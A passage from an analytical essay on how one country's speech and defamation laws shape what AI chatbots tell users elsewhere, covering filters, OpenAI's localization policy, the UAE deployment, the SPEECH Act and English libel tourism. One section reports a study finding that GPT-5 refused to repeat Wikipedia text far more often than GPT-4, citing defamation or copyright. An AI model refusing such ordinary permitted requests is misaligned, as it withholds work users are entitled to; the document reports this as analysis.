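An output filter is more dependable against a banned topic, since it doesn't rely on the model to interpret the rule. The company pays to build and test it in each language, and checking every answer adds some delay. A filter that matches words will miss a paraphrase. It may also block a history lesson that quotes a Holocaust denier to refute him.

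Post-training, the method OpenAI chose for the Emirati version of ChatGPT, gives the company more control over dialect, tone and political outlook. But the company must test the variant and probably repeat much of the work whenever it replaces the underlying model. The results are also hard to predict. When Col and Chan used a low-compute form of fine-tuning to stop two models from dropping place names into their answers, one barely changed and the other got worse.

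Withholding a feature is the simplest method and the least likely to let a forbidden answer through. According to *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026), OpenAI planned to release ChatGPT's age prediction in the EU some weeks later than elsewhere because of regional requirements. X used a narrower block in January 2026, stopping Grok from making certain images of real people in countries where such images are illegal. But withholding a feature also deprives users of its lawful uses.

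Instructions and filters are probably the cheap form of separate treatment in the earlier cost example, and a permanently maintained variant the expensive one. A company that has the choice will therefore try to meet a local speech law without changing the model's weights. This favors the territorial view for any rule that an instruction or a filter can express.

### What OpenAI lets a country change

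OpenAI's localization policy of February 2026 adopts much of the territorial view. OpenAI wants its systems to speak in local languages and accents, respect local laws and reflect cultural norms. In a pilot for students in Estonia, ChatGPT draws on the local curriculum and teaching methods. The policy allows localization to change language and tone but not the substance or balance of facts.

If the law requires OpenAI to leave something out of ChatGPT's answers, the company promises to tell the user in each response what type of information was removed and why, without revealing the content. It also promises to mark anything it adds. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* mentions a related commitment never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT.

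These promises are hard to reconcile. An account of a king's reign that omits the accusations against him is not balanced, whatever its tone. The notice partly remedies this, because readers at least learn that they should look elsewhere. It could also help outsiders apply the effective governance test, since a notice in country A and a full answer in country B would show that the law has stopped at the border.

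The notice works only if OpenAI knows that a legal requirement caused the omission. A filter can record which rule it applied, but a model that has learned to avoid a subject may omit it without any such record. If OpenAI removes an answer worldwide after a complaint from country A and then adopts the removal as its own policy, it may conclude that it has no legally required omission to report.

The promises about facts and notices also cover only what OpenAI offers directly to consumers. Other deployments, including those for governments, come under a shorter list of limits, the "red-line principles" in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave. According to the localization policy, these principles rule out using the models to help with persecution or mass surveillance, manipulate people, or erode participation in civic processes. A chatbot that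 praises the government deploying it might stay within those limits.

### Two versions of ChatGPT in the UAE

The United Arab Emirates may end up with both kinds of deployment. OpenAI officials told Semafor that the planned Emirati version of ChatGPT is meant for the government's use. This version is meant to fit the local dialect, speech restrictions and the monarchy's political line. OpenAI's partner in the project is G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group chaired by a brother of the UAE's president who is also the country's national security adviser.

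OpenAI planned to have the general ChatGPT, which stays available in the UAE, tell users when a request triggers a restriction under Emirati law. In a hypothetical example from Semafor, a user who asks about gay rights in a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content might get a message that the request violates local law.

For ordinary residents, the general version matters more. About 60% of people in the UAE aged 18 to 24 use ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI figures reported in Gulf News' *ChatGPT creator OpenAI has announced a new feature for UAE business users*. A customized version could still reach the public as well as officials. When OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Countries, its program for governments, it offered partner states a customized ChatGPT for their citizens.

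The partnership has since grown in a different direction. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi on November 2, 2026. In one project, OpenAI's models help officials check permit applications against the emirate's rules, starting with food imports, but officials make the final decisions. Work on the partnership began early in the year, according to *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026). A G42 subsidiary also signed a five-year agreement to bring OpenAI's models to the country's government, businesses and schools. It is unclear whether OpenAI has delivered the politically tuned chatbot that Semafor described.

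The permit project runs on computers inside the UAE. Local computing makes it easier to keep one country's version separate, as the territorial view predicts, but it also gives the state more to seize. By Goldsmith and Wu's reasoning, a company with data centers, a five-year contract and royal customers in Abu Dhabi will find it harder to refuse a demand about the general ChatGPT than a company that only has users there. Such a demand would affect other countries only if OpenAI met it by changing a model they also use.

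### Travelers, business customers and shared languages

Travelers are hard to assign to a single country. A Thai citizen on holiday in Sydney has a Thai account, perhaps a Thai bank card, and an Australian network address. If the provider goes by the network address, the traveler gets Australian answers until returning to Thailand. If it goes by the account, Thai law determines what someone in Australia reads. The second choice has some basis, since states claim some authority over their citizens abroad, but it abandons the idea that the law stops at the border.

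*Whose Truth?* (Janowicz, 2025) argues for AI systems whose behavior varies with geography, and points out that Google Maps already draws some borders according to the user's location. According to the paper, a system needs to know both where users come from and where they are before it can make statements about Kashmir, which India and Pakistan dispute. When a user's origin and location differ, the provider must still decide which one counts.

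Business customers hide the user's location from the model's provider. Suppose a travel agency in country B builds a chatbot on a model it rents through an API, and runs it on servers in country A. The provider sees a request from country A, although the person asking is in country B. If Gemini applied legal restrictions the same way Chen and Koudas found it chose sources, that person would get country A's answers. ChatGPT's answers would depend on what the agency's software declares. When Chen and Koudas declared nothing, ChatGPT in effect answered for an unspecified user in the United States.

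The provider could require customers to pass on each user's country, which would mean sharing more personal data. It could instead make customers responsible by contract for following local law, but this works only if they can adjust the model's answers. A travel agency can add its own filter for insults to a king, but as the Oversight Board warned, it may be unable to override a restriction in the model itself.

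Models already treat a user's language as a substitute for location, which can lead them to describe the wrong country's law. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven American and Chinese models 60 short prompts about laws and public services, such as "Legal protections for freedom of expression," without naming a country. When the instructions demanded a single answer, 74.5% of the answers to English prompts assumed American rules, and 53.3% of the answers to Chinese prompts assumed China's. A Chinese speaker in Toronto who asks what people may lawfully say could therefore be told China's law instead of Canada's. Wang and Suresh recommend that chatbots ask for the user's location or state which country an answer covers.

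*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models in 12 languages on 44 questions whose answers differ by country, such as the legal drinking age. In languages other than English, the models gave the American answer about 50% of the time, though it fit only 26% of cases. Among countries that share a language, they favored those with larger populations. In French, an official language in 29 countries, they did well for France but badly for Haiti, Congo and Mali.

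Neither study tested censorship, and both left out the location data that a consumer app might supply. But a company that chose which speech law to apply based on the user's language would probably reproduce the same ranking. Haitians would get French restrictions and German-speaking Swiss would get German ones, though neither country had asked for them. Language is a more plausible way for a law to take effect abroad than a mistaken network lookup, because it would affect nearly everyone who speaks the language in the smaller country.

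### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model cannot tell where people use downloaded copies. A copy running on a laptop sends no requests to the developer, who therefore has no network address to look up and no way to apply a filter. Semafor notes that people in countries with strict censorship may turn to such models, some of which are becoming small enough to run on a phone.

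A strict state can still use Goldsmith and Wu's methods on people and businesses within its reach. It can punish residents who offer the model to others, or order network operators to block the sites that distribute it. These measures would deter many people, but a copy already on somebody's phone is much harder to control than an account with OpenAI.

A restriction trained into a model's weights goes wherever people copy those weights, including countries where no law requires it. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, uses the term "local censorship" for refusals that R1 does not share with comparison models such as OpenAI's o1, Gemini and Llama. "Local" here means peculiar to one model. If training put such refusals into R1's weights, users with the necessary skill can try to train them out, but most people who use the model through somebody else's app won't know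 they are there.

### Why defamation is harder to confine

A category ban suits geo-blocking because the company knows the forbidden subject in advance. It can write and test a filter for insults to the Thai king, then switch it on in Thailand. It can't write a comparable filter for defamation because a model may invent a crime for any of millions of people, in wording nobody can predict. A filter could block all accusations against named people, but it would also block true reports of convictions, since a sentence's wording doesn't show whether it is true.

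The reader's location is a weaker guide to which law should apply in a defamation case than in a case about Holocaust denial. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* lists the location of the people a system affects as one possible basis for choosing the law. A state that bans Holocaust denial is usually concerned about readers on its own territory. But a defamed mayor who lives in country A may have relatives, business partners or voters who read about him in country B. Blocking the answer only in country A might satisfy a court there but leave part of the damage in place.

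Once the mayor complains, the company at least knows which statement to deal with. It has its own reasons to correct a known error everywhere, and a worldwide fix needs less checking than a local one. Gemini's sources differed between countries even on questions unrelated to place, so a false story might disappear from answers in Munich and still appear in Dublin.

The lost court file is the harder case, because the report of the mayor's conviction may be true. Here the company can block answers that link the mayor to bribery for users in country A and leave them available in country B. One such block takes very little work. With thousands of them, people have to decide which countries each block covers, keep it from affecting answers about other people with the same name, and remove it if a court later rules for the company. Deleting the answer everywhere avoids some of that work.

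OpenAI's promised notice causes a further problem. "Some information about the royal family has been removed because of local law" contains no accusation, but a notice that the company has removed information about the mayor's criminal record would repeat the insinuation that the mayor wanted gone. The company would have to drop the notice or make it so vague that it told the reader almost nothing.

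The company may prefer to prevent complaints by making the model more careful about accusations in general. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) asked models to repeat text from Wikipedia and recorded the reasons they gave for refusing. GPT-5 cited defamation, copyright or classified information far more often than GPT-4, although, according to the study, Wikipedia's content is unlikely to expose AI companies to much legal risk. Like the explanations in the Oversight Board's test, these reasons are weak evidence, and they do not identify any country's law as the cause. But if the caution comes from training, the company can't switch it off for users in country B as it could a filter. Those users would get the same refusal as users in country A, even if the company located every user correctly.

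## The case that American law and company policy decide

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in the United States, along with much of their property and many of the people who build their models. A foreign court needs an American judge's help to seize that property, and American judges refuse to enforce most foreign rulings against speech that American law protects. The lawyers who write the companies' rules also tend to think about speech in American terms. On this view, someone can win a speech case in another country and still change little of what a chatbot tells people, because people in California decide how the models behave.

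The legal claim and the claim about company policy need separate evidence, because a company could have full protection under American law and still choose to build an overly cautious model.

### What a foreign judgment has to show in an American court

In 2010, after several English libel suits against American authors, Congress passed the SPEECH Act, a shield law against foreign libel judgments. In the Act's findings, Congress warned that one country's strict libel law could, through the internet, limit what people everywhere say about public affairs. American courts had already generally refused to enforce such judgments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The SPEECH Act* (2010), but under state rules that left judges some discretion.

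The Act forbids federal and state courts to enforce a foreign defamation judgment unless the person who won it proves two things. The first is that the foreign law protected speech in that case at least as well as the First Amendment and the law of the state where the American court sits, or that an American court applying those laws would also have found the defendant liable. The second is that the foreign court's power over the defendant satisfied American standards of due process. A defendant who argued the case abroad and lost can still resist enforcement in the United States.

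Suppose the mayor with the lost court file wins in country A because the company can't prove his old conviction. He then asks a California court to enforce the judgment against the company's account there. Country A's law protected speech less than American law does, because it made the company prove that its statement was true. The mayor must therefore show that he would have won under American law, which would require him to prove that the statement was false and made with actual malice. Without the file, he probably can't prove it was false.

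A third test applies when the defendant provides an interactive computer service, such as a website or search engine. The judgment must then also be consistent with Section 230, as if the information had been provided in the United States. Goldman (2010) pointed out in *New Anti-Libel Tourism Act (HR 2765) Extends 47 USC 230* that Congress had in effect extended Section 230 to foreign judgments. This test could by itself protect a forum that carries its users' posts, but it may do little for an AI company. If a chatbot's answer is the company's own words, as the Munich court held of Google's summaries, Section 230 does not cover it. The mayor would still have to pass the other two tests.

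Once a foreign court has entered judgment against an American company, the company can ask a federal court to declare the judgment unenforceable without waiting for the plaintiff to try to collect, though the company then bears the burden of proof. The message board InvestorsHub did this in 2011 after the Canadian company Mina Mar won $100,000 against it in Canada. Mina Mar soon gave up, according to RCFP's *SPEECH Act celebrates one year anniversary, as its influence spreads overseas*.

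If the defendant defeats enforcement on any of the three tests, the Act also requires the court to make the plaintiff pay the defendant a reasonable attorney's fee, unless the circumstances are exceptional. The Act gives no matching right to a plaintiff who succeeds.

### The hotel owners and the blogger

The leading case began with a corruption scandal in Louisiana. Aaron Broussard, the president of Jefferson Parish, owned property in Nova Scotia near Trout Point Lodge, a hotel run by Vaughn Perret and Charles Leary. In early 2010 Doug Handshoe, a Mississippi blogger, began writing that the hotel and its owners were linked to Broussard, who later pleaded guilty to bribery and theft. A New Orleans newspaper had made a similar claim and retracted it, but Handshoe continued to make his, along with a good deal of abuse about the owners' sexuality.

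The hotel and its owners sued Handshoe in Nova Scotia. He did not appear, so the court treated him as having admitted the claims and awarded $425,000 in damages. It also ordered him to remove everything he had published about the plaintiffs and never to name them again. In March 2012 the plaintiffs took the judgment to Mississippi to collect the money.

They lost there, and in September 2013 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld the decision. In *Trout Point Lodge, Limited v. Handshoe* (2013), Judge Elrod quickly ruled out the first way of passing the speech test. Canadian law presumes that a defamatory statement is false and requires the defendant to prove it true, so it protected Handshoe less than American law would have.

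The second way took longer, because Handshoe's failure to appear counted as an admission. Elrod held that a Mississippi court would still not have found him liable on the same complaint. The complaint rarely made clear which of his statements were false, and one passage referred to "true and false innuendo". Some of the posts were insults, which count as opinion. Calling a statement false, without more, was a legal conclusion, which a defendant does not admit by failing to appear.

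Handshoe therefore won without showing that he had told the truth. The lower court could not tell from the record whether the hotel owners had any connection with Broussard's crimes, and under the Act that uncertainty counted against them. The Supreme Court had made the same choice about unprovable statements in *Hepps*, and here it was applied to a foreign judgment.

In December 2013 the lower court awarded Handshoe $48,000 in attorneys' fees, about $7,000 less than he requested. The hotel owners had argued that his vulgarity made the circumstances exceptional. The court thought this argument would probably have succeeded if Congress had meant judges to consider the nature of the speech, but it found no evidence that Congress had, as Goldman recounts in *SPEECH Act Defendant Gets $48,000 In Attorneys’ Fees*.

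Goldman (2013), in *Big Victory In Effort To Curb Libel Tourism*, expected the ruling to discourage such suits, since a plaintiff who can't enforce a judgment has spent money for nothing. Goldman had been a defense expert in a related lawsuit, but the reasoning is sound for a defendant like Handshoe, whose creditors could collect only in Mississippi.

### What the Act leaves exposed

The Act protects an AI company less because it binds only American courts, and a court in country A can still take the company's money from local accounts. Kurt Wimmer, a media lawyer who had worked to get the law passed, told RCFP that it protects American journalists only from judgments enforced in the United States. Multinational companies remain exposed, so the law most helps small publishers with no property abroad.

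American statutes also don't prevent country A from questioning the company's local manager, prosecuting an executive who lands at its airport or blocking the service. The SPEECH Act would protect the company's bank account in California from the mayor, but it wouldn't protect the 50 million dollars a year that the company earned in country A in the earlier cost example. A company that wants to keep that revenue will probably obey country A's court without anyone asking an American judge to enforce the ruling.

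The Act also gives AI companies less protection against the remedies that matter most to them. It deals with final judgments, whereas the Munich injunction was a quick order backed by fines that German authorities can collect themselves. The Act also applies only to defamation and similar claims, so it does not cover a fine for breaking a ban on Holocaust denial.

Even people whom the Act fully protects may stay cautious. Udis Sanchez Lord, a Missouri author, lost a Canadian suit over a family memoir and then defeated an attempt to collect more than $50,000 from her in the United States. She told RCFP that she stopped writing books because of the incident. One author's experience can't show how common this is, but the expense and worry of a case can discourage someone who never pays the judgment. A large AI company can bear the worry more easily, but dropping an answer is also a smaller loss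 than giving up writing books.

### Washington's campaign against foreign speech rules

Since 2025 the American government has tried to protect more than companies' money. On August 21, 2025, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, wrote to more than a dozen technology companies. The FTC named Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and X among the recipients, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

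Ferguson worried that companies might simplify their operations by applying foreign rules everywhere, censoring Americans even when the foreign law did not require it, and that foreign governments might be counting on this. He argued in the letter that this could break the American ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Customers do not expect a company to censor them to please a foreign power, so doing it without telling them might be deceptive. Applying a foreign rule to people outside that country might also be unfair in itself. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a commentary from an association of privacy professionals, called these legal theories novel.

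If companies take the threat seriously, the calculation in the earlier example changes. Separate treatment cost 5 million dollars there, so a change for everyone made sense only if it cost the company less than that elsewhere. A 10% chance of a dispute costing 60 million dollars adds 6 million to the expected cost of including Americans, which rules out even a change that no customer would notice. Users in Kenya might also benefit, because a company that already maintains two versions could limit the stricter one to country A. But it could instead give the stricter version to everyone outside the United States, in case other countries complain next.

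The threat's weakness is that the FTC would have to find out why an answer disappeared. A company that removed the mayor's old conviction from its model's answers worldwide could say it was following its ordinary policy on unverified accusations.

The Republican-led House Judiciary Committee has made similar accusations against the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Ferguson quotes a July 2025 staff report that accused the law of encouraging companies to censor speech outside Europe. *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans*, from R Street, a think tank that supports new legislation, describes a committee report on more than 100 closed meetings in which European regulators pressed social media companies for worldwide moderation rules. These meetings are evidence of what regulators wanted, but showing that European law governed Americans would also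 require knowing which rules the companies would have adopted anyway.

In December 2025 the State Department restricted visas for Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and several campaigners against online hate and disinformation. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called them agents of a "global censorship-industrial complex". The law professor David Kaye (2026), in *The Trump Lie About Europe and Why it Matters*, replied that the accusation was false and that European law does not discriminate between viewpoints. A House bill, the *No Censors on our Shores Act of 2025*, would go further and allow the deportation of foreign officials who took part in censoring Americans. It reached the House calendar in April 2026.

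Other bills would extend the SPEECH Act's approach beyond defamation. The federal GRANITE Act, introduced on August 27, 2026, would stop American courts from enforcing foreign judgments, fines, orders and demands based on laws that restrict speech in ways the First Amendment forbids. An American who received such a demand could sue the foreign government, but only for a declaration that the demand is unenforceable. According to Byrne's *U.S. Web Censorship Shield Law Tracker* (2026), Wyoming's House passed a harsher version that allowed damages, but the bill ran out of time in the state Senate. West Virginia's bill died in committee, and a New Hampshire legislator filed another in September.

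Preston Byrne, who helped write the Wyoming bill, also represents the message board 4chan, which the British regulator Ofcom has fined £20,000 and then £520,000. In *America Strikes Back Against Foreign Censors With The Rulli GRANITE Act* (Byrne, 2026), he counts at least 197 Ofcom notices to American recipients between February 2025 and April 2026, of which the recipients publicly refused four. He concludes that most companies gave in, but his figures can't establish that, since a company may have ignored a notice quietly or complied only for British users. Open defiance does seem rare, even among companies that can invoke the First Amendment.

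The GRANITE Act would change little for a company with offices in Europe. In *GRANITE ACT*, Alexandersson (2026) notes that most large social media companies have European subsidiaries, often in Ireland, whose property EU regulators could still reach. He adds that the bill leaves the Brussels Effect untouched, because companies could still change their worldwide rules to stay in the European market.

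The EU has not backed down. In late 2025 it fined X 120 million euros, its first penalty under the Digital Services Act. In September 2026 the U.S. Justice Department applied to support X's challenge in an EU court. Thomas Regnier, a spokesperson for the European Commission, said that the EU has a "sovereign right" to make laws that protect its citizens and that it would defend the fine, as Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. Regulators objected to X's blue checkmarks as a deceptive design that could expose users to scams, so the case is a poor example of European censorship. It does show a limit of American protection, because the U.S. government had to go before European judges to help an American company contest a fine in Europe.

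Ferguson and the bills' supporters want new measures because they think foreign rules are changing what Americans see. If they are right, the SPEECH Act and the First Amendment have not been enough to prevent this, which counts against the view that American law already decides.

### Rules that companies write for themselves

The argument about company policy does not depend on the outcome of such fights. No statute specifies how a chatbot should describe a politician or how much it should say about a private person, so someone at the company has to decide.

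Social media companies faced the same task earlier. *The New Governors* (2018), by the law professor Kate Klonick, traces how Facebook, YouTube and Twitter developed their speech rules. American lawyers schooled in the First Amendment oversaw much of the work and brought its presumption in favor of speech with them. They didn't have to, because the First Amendment restrains only the government and private companies may delete what they like. Klonick also stresses business reasons, since a platform that disgusts its users will lose them. The companies came to ban some hate speech that American law protects.

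Klonick describes an early dispute over a category ban. In 2007 Turkey objected to YouTube videos that insulted Atatürk, the founder of the republic. Google, which owned YouTube, blocked users in Turkey from seeing videos that broke Turkish law, but it refused a prosecutor's demand to block the videos worldwide, and Turkey cut off the site. Google decided how far Turkish law would reach and accepted the loss of a market. The company-policy view fits this case well, although Google could block individual videos by country, which made the decision easier than it would be for a change to a model's weights.

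AI companies now publish comparable decisions and train their models to follow them. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec told models to comply with applicable laws and to refuse requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if it was available online, but generally allowed public information about public figures. It also told models to describe the significant views on contested topics fairly. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, similarly asks Claude to give balanced information on contested political questions and to show restraint in volunteering opinions.

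A company's rules for its model can affect users everywhere, because training builds them into the weights. American law requires hardly any of these rules. For example, a company could lawfully sell Americans a chatbot that always argued for one political party. When a user in another country gets a balanced answer about abortion, the company's preference explains it better than any country's speech law does.

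The treatment of real people is harder to explain this way. OpenAI's rule against revealing information that is already online is stricter than what American law usually requires of publishers, and it resembles European data protection law. OpenAI may think the rule is right, or European regulators may have influenced it, but the document alone doesn't show which.

In its constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude to weigh the legal, financial and reputational harm that Claude's behavior could cause the company. Foreign law can therefore shape company policy without anyone deciding to apply it abroad. Suppose training makes a model wary of making accusations because they could get its maker sued. The risk may come mostly from countries with plaintiff-friendly law, but the model would be just as wary with a user in Chicago. Under the effective governance test, that wariness would count as an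 effect of foreign law, so not everything that companies call policy supports the view that policy decides.

### Whether this makes the United States country A

An obvious objection is that this view replaces one country's influence with another's. People in Nairobi or Jakarta have no more say over the First Amendment than over German defamation law, and American lawyers' ideas about speech may seem as foreign to them as a ban on insulting the Thai king seems to people in Chicago.

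The effective governance test gives a mixed result. American speech law mostly permits answers without requiring them. A company that leaves the report about the mayor online in country B does so by choice, so the test is not met. The test is also not met when a model assumes American rules in answering a question about free expression, as Wang and Suresh found, if the habit comes from the training text. People in country B may dislike either result, but American law did not require it.

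What a company wants its models to say depends partly on the legal risk it faces. If American courts made publishers prove the truth of every accusation, OpenAI and Anthropic would face that burden in the country where most of their property is, and they would probably train more cautious models for everyone. Users in country B therefore get franker answers than they would if American law were that strict. This hardly amounts to government by the United States, though, because country B can still impose a stricter rule on its own territory. When country A's law leads a company to withhold a true answer from users in country B, they have no such remedy, because their legislature can permit the answer but can't easily make the company give it.

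The American government could meet the test in other ways. The State Department has already set up a website, freedom.gov, to help Europeans get around their governments' blocks, according to Tech Policy Press' *Wyoming's GRANITE Act Hints at Global Speech Battle to Come*. Pressure on an AI company would be a more serious intervention than a website people choose to visit. If an official threatened to cancel a company's contracts unless its model became more favorable to the president, and the company retrained the model, users in Nairobi would get the more favorable answers too.

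Senators Ted Cruz and Ron Wyden, who belong to opposing parties, have proposed a remedy for that kind of pressure. Their JAWBONE Act would allow lawsuits against federal agencies and officials who coerce private companies, including providers of AI systems, into suppressing protected speech. A Senate committee approved it in September 2026, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Senate Committee Passes Bi-Partisan Bill to Protect Against Government Jawboning*. The bill does not prove that officials have changed a model's answers this way. But having most of its property and staff in the United States, which is supposed to protect a company from foreign courts, would also make a threat from federal officials much harder to resist than a letter from the mayor's lawyers.

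## What libel tourism did to publishers

Publishers faced strict foreign defamation law decades before AI companies did. From the 1990s, rich people from Russia, Saudi Arabia and elsewhere sued in London over books and articles meant mainly for readers in other countries. *Free Speech Is Not For Sale*, a 2009 report by English PEN and Index on Censorship, argued that English libel law was chilling speech around the world, and the US Congress passed the SPEECH Act on much the same belief. If they were right, one country's plaintiff-friendly law has already limited what people elsewhere can read. Court records offer surprisingly little evidence of this, though they are a poor place to look for it.

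### Publication wherever someone reads

Defamation law treats a statement as published wherever somebody reads or hears it. This mattered little for printed newspapers because most copies stayed near home, but a web page can have readers in every country on the day it appears.

In October 2000 *Barron's*, an American financial magazine owned by Dow Jones, ran an article about Joseph Gutnick, a Melbourne businessman. Dow Jones put it online from servers in New Jersey. The site had about 550,000 subscribers, of whom some 1,700 paid with Australian credit cards. Gutnick sued in his home state of Victoria. Dow Jones argued that publication took place in New Jersey, where it uploaded the article. Under that rule, a publisher would need to know only the law of the place where it kept its servers.

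The High Court of Australia rejected this in *Dow Jones v. Gutnick* (2002). The judges reasoned that defamation law protects reputation, and that the damage occurs where a reader takes in the words, which for a web page is ordinarily where the reader downloads it. Dow Jones had warned that publishers would have to check every article against the law of every country "from Afghanistan to Zimbabwe". In the main judgment, the judges called this fear unreal, because a publisher knows whom its article is about and can nearly always tell from that which country's law the person could use. Gutnick was hardly a libel tourist, since he lived in Victoria and claimed only for harm to his reputation there.

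English courts accepted weaker connections. In 2000 the House of Lords allowed two Russian businessmen, Boris Berezovsky and Nikolai Glushkov, to sue the American magazine *Forbes* in London, although fewer than 2,000 copies had gone to the UK. According to the *New Statesman*, the case opened the way for many others, but *Forbes* settled it in 2003 without apologizing or paying damages or costs.

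*Bin Mahfouz v. Ehrenfeld* (2005) concerned *Funding Evil*, an American-published book in which the New York author Rachel Ehrenfeld had accused the Saudi banker Khalid bin Mahfouz of financing terrorism. Buyers in England had obtained 23 copies, mostly from online shops. Bin Mahfouz and two of his sons sued in London. Ehrenfeld refused to take part, so the judge never tested her evidence. He awarded each claimant £10,000 plus costs and barred further publication in England and Wales.

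Ehrenfeld did not pay, and Americans could still buy the book. The order fails the effective governance test because it changed only what people in England and Wales could obtain. Ehrenfeld argued in a later American lawsuit that the judgment was also chilling her work at home. If so, English law affected American readers in a way that no English judge had ordered.

### Three counts and their definitions

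How common such cases were depends on the definition of libel tourism. Kenneth Clarke, then justice secretary, defined it narrowly in a speech reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Defamation Bill Debate* (2012). He applied the term to cases in which two people from the same foreign country fought in London because "half a dozen copies" of a foreign publication had in theory reached a bookstall there. He did not apply it to suits over a publication in England or against a defendant who lived in England.

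In 2010, the Ministry of Justice's Libel Working Group published a count based on the addresses on claim forms, and the legal publisher Sweet & Maxwell counted reported cases. The Coalition Against SLAPPs in Europe later compiled a list of SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation), which are meant to silence critics. *UK is SLAPP tourism capital of Europe* (Majid, 2022) gives the coalition's figures for cross-border cases.

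| Count | Cases examined | What it looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libel Working Group | 219 High Court claims from 2009 | A party with a foreign address | 34 (15.5%) |
| Sweet & Maxwell | 83 reported defamation cases, 2009–10 | Libel tourism, as the publisher classed it | 3 (3.6%) |
| CASE | 62 cross-border suits, 2010–2021, that its members considered abusive | Suits brought in the UK | 15 (24%) |

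The first figure often appears with the wrong percentage. Inforrm's *Libel Tourism*, a post on a media law blog, gives the 34 cases as 8% of 219, but they are about 15.5%. *A dearth of data about defamation cases in England and Wales* (Townend, 2012) cites the annex to the Working Group's report for the same two numbers, so the mistake is in the percentage. The 8% may refer to a smaller group of cases. Inforrm lists 13 cases in which claimants from outside the EU sued English defendants and five in which an English claimant sued at least one defendant abroad, for a total of 18, or 8.2% of 219.

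Even 15.5% overstates libel tourism in Clarke's sense, because it counts claimants with a foreign address. That would include a Canadian who sues a London newspaper over an article sold in London. Inforrm found no case among the 219 in which a foreigner sued another foreigner over a few stray copies. But the review was incomplete. Townend notes that official statistics record 298 defamation claims for 2009, so it may have missed more than a quarter of them.

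Sweet & Maxwell's total has a different weakness, because it covers only reported cases and most claims never produce a report. Reported cases had risen from 57 to 83 in two years, according to New Law Journal's *Libel tourism doubts* (2010). Critics also complained that nobody could check how Sweet & Maxwell had sorted the cases, because it did not name them. Still, both counts suggest that libel tourism was rare in court. LSE's *Missing the wood with no excuses*, a comment by academics who opposed the reform bill, concluded that libel tourism in court was "all but a figment of the imagination".

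CASE's 24% doesn't contradict this, because the first two counts measure the share of English cases that had a foreign element, while CASE's figure is the share of cross-border suits on its list that were brought in the UK. The list includes only suits that member groups heard about, so it can't be used to estimate a total.

Wragg (2024), in *SLAPPs in England and Wales*, reviewed each of the coalition's British entries. The public database had 26, or 19 after removing entries that described the same dispute. Five concerned one book, Catherine Belton's *Putin's People*. Two were actions by energy companies against protesters, and another was about redactions in an internal report on possible misconduct by a Serious Fraud Office investigator. Wragg accepted only one as a true SLAPP, a suit by the Serbian businessman Stanko Subotic that a judge threw out in 2013 because the damage to his reputation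 in England was too slight to justify a trial.

The Society of Media Lawyers, most of whose prominent members act for claimants, helped pay for Wragg's paper. The funding doesn't affect the duplicates, which anyone can verify, but the classification of the suits is easier to dispute. When a publisher settled and corrected its text, Wragg generally concluded that the suit could not have been abusive. HarperCollins admitted that it had no evidence for some of the claims in Belton's book. But a publisher that can't afford a trial may also settle over a passage it believes, and outsiders will find it hard to tell that settlement from one that corrects a real error.

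Wragg also points out that several claims on the list failed because their connection with England was too weak, and takes this as a sign that the system works. But the system protected only defendants who could keep paying lawyers until they won.

### What never reaches a court

The number of judgments is a poor guide to the number of threats. In 2011 claimants issued 165 defamation claims, according to Townend, but only 28 cases reached a full trial or a summary judgment that year. Most of the rest presumably ended in settlement or withdrawal. Lawyers also send letters before any claim is issued, and nobody counts them. Authors and editors decide to leave things out before any letter is sent, so a law that frightened every publisher into silence would produce no court cases.

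The UK Government's *Draft Defamation Bill*, a consultation paper from March 2011, accepted that research had found few foreign litigants. It still proposed a new rule on jurisdiction, partly because campaign groups had said that threats from wealthy foreigners stifled investigations whether or not a suit followed.

The threats work because libel cases are expensive. A defense lawyer told Majid that a publisher might spend £1.5 million getting to trial and that the other side could spend double. The loser usually pays both sides' costs, so a defeat could cost £4.5 million before damages. If a scholarly book is likely to earn its publisher £20,000, a chance of more than about 0.44% of being sued and losing would make it not worth the financial risk, even if the editor believed every word. JUSTICE's *HC2R briefing on Defamation Bill* (2012) cites an Oxford study that found England and Wales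 by far the most expensive place in Europe to conduct a defamation case. Wragg disputes comparisons of this kind but agrees that English costs are extremely high.

Some evidence suggests that the threats cross borders. In 2020 the Foreign Policy Centre, a think tank, surveyed journalists around the world who investigate financial crime. Majid reports that the UK was by far the most common source of legal threats outside the journalists' own countries. The survey can't show how many stories the threats stopped, because journalists often keep quiet about replies marked "private and confidential", and a reporter may blame a lawyer's letter for dropping a story that was weak anyway. Wragg saw merit in the argument that threats suppress stories, but knew of no proper research on how often they do.

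### Two books at Cambridge University Press

In 2006 Cambridge University Press published *Alms for Jihad*, a study of Islamic charities and terrorism by the Americans J. Millard Burr and Robert O. Collins. Bin Mahfouz complained about its statements about him. In 2007 the publisher apologized, paid damages and costs, pulped the unsold copies and asked libraries around the world to withdraw theirs. Burr and Collins stood by the book and did not join the settlement. The American Library Association advised libraries in the United States to keep their copies.

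This is probably as close as libel tourism came to meeting the effective governance test. Readers in the United States could no longer buy a new copy, even though an American court would have required bin Mahfouz to prove the allegations false. It is unclear what the press wanted. It said publicly that the allegations were wrong, and if it believed this, it had its own reason to correct them. But correcting some passages does not require destroying the book. The press also didn't have to treat all countries alike, since publishers often sell different editions in Britain and America.

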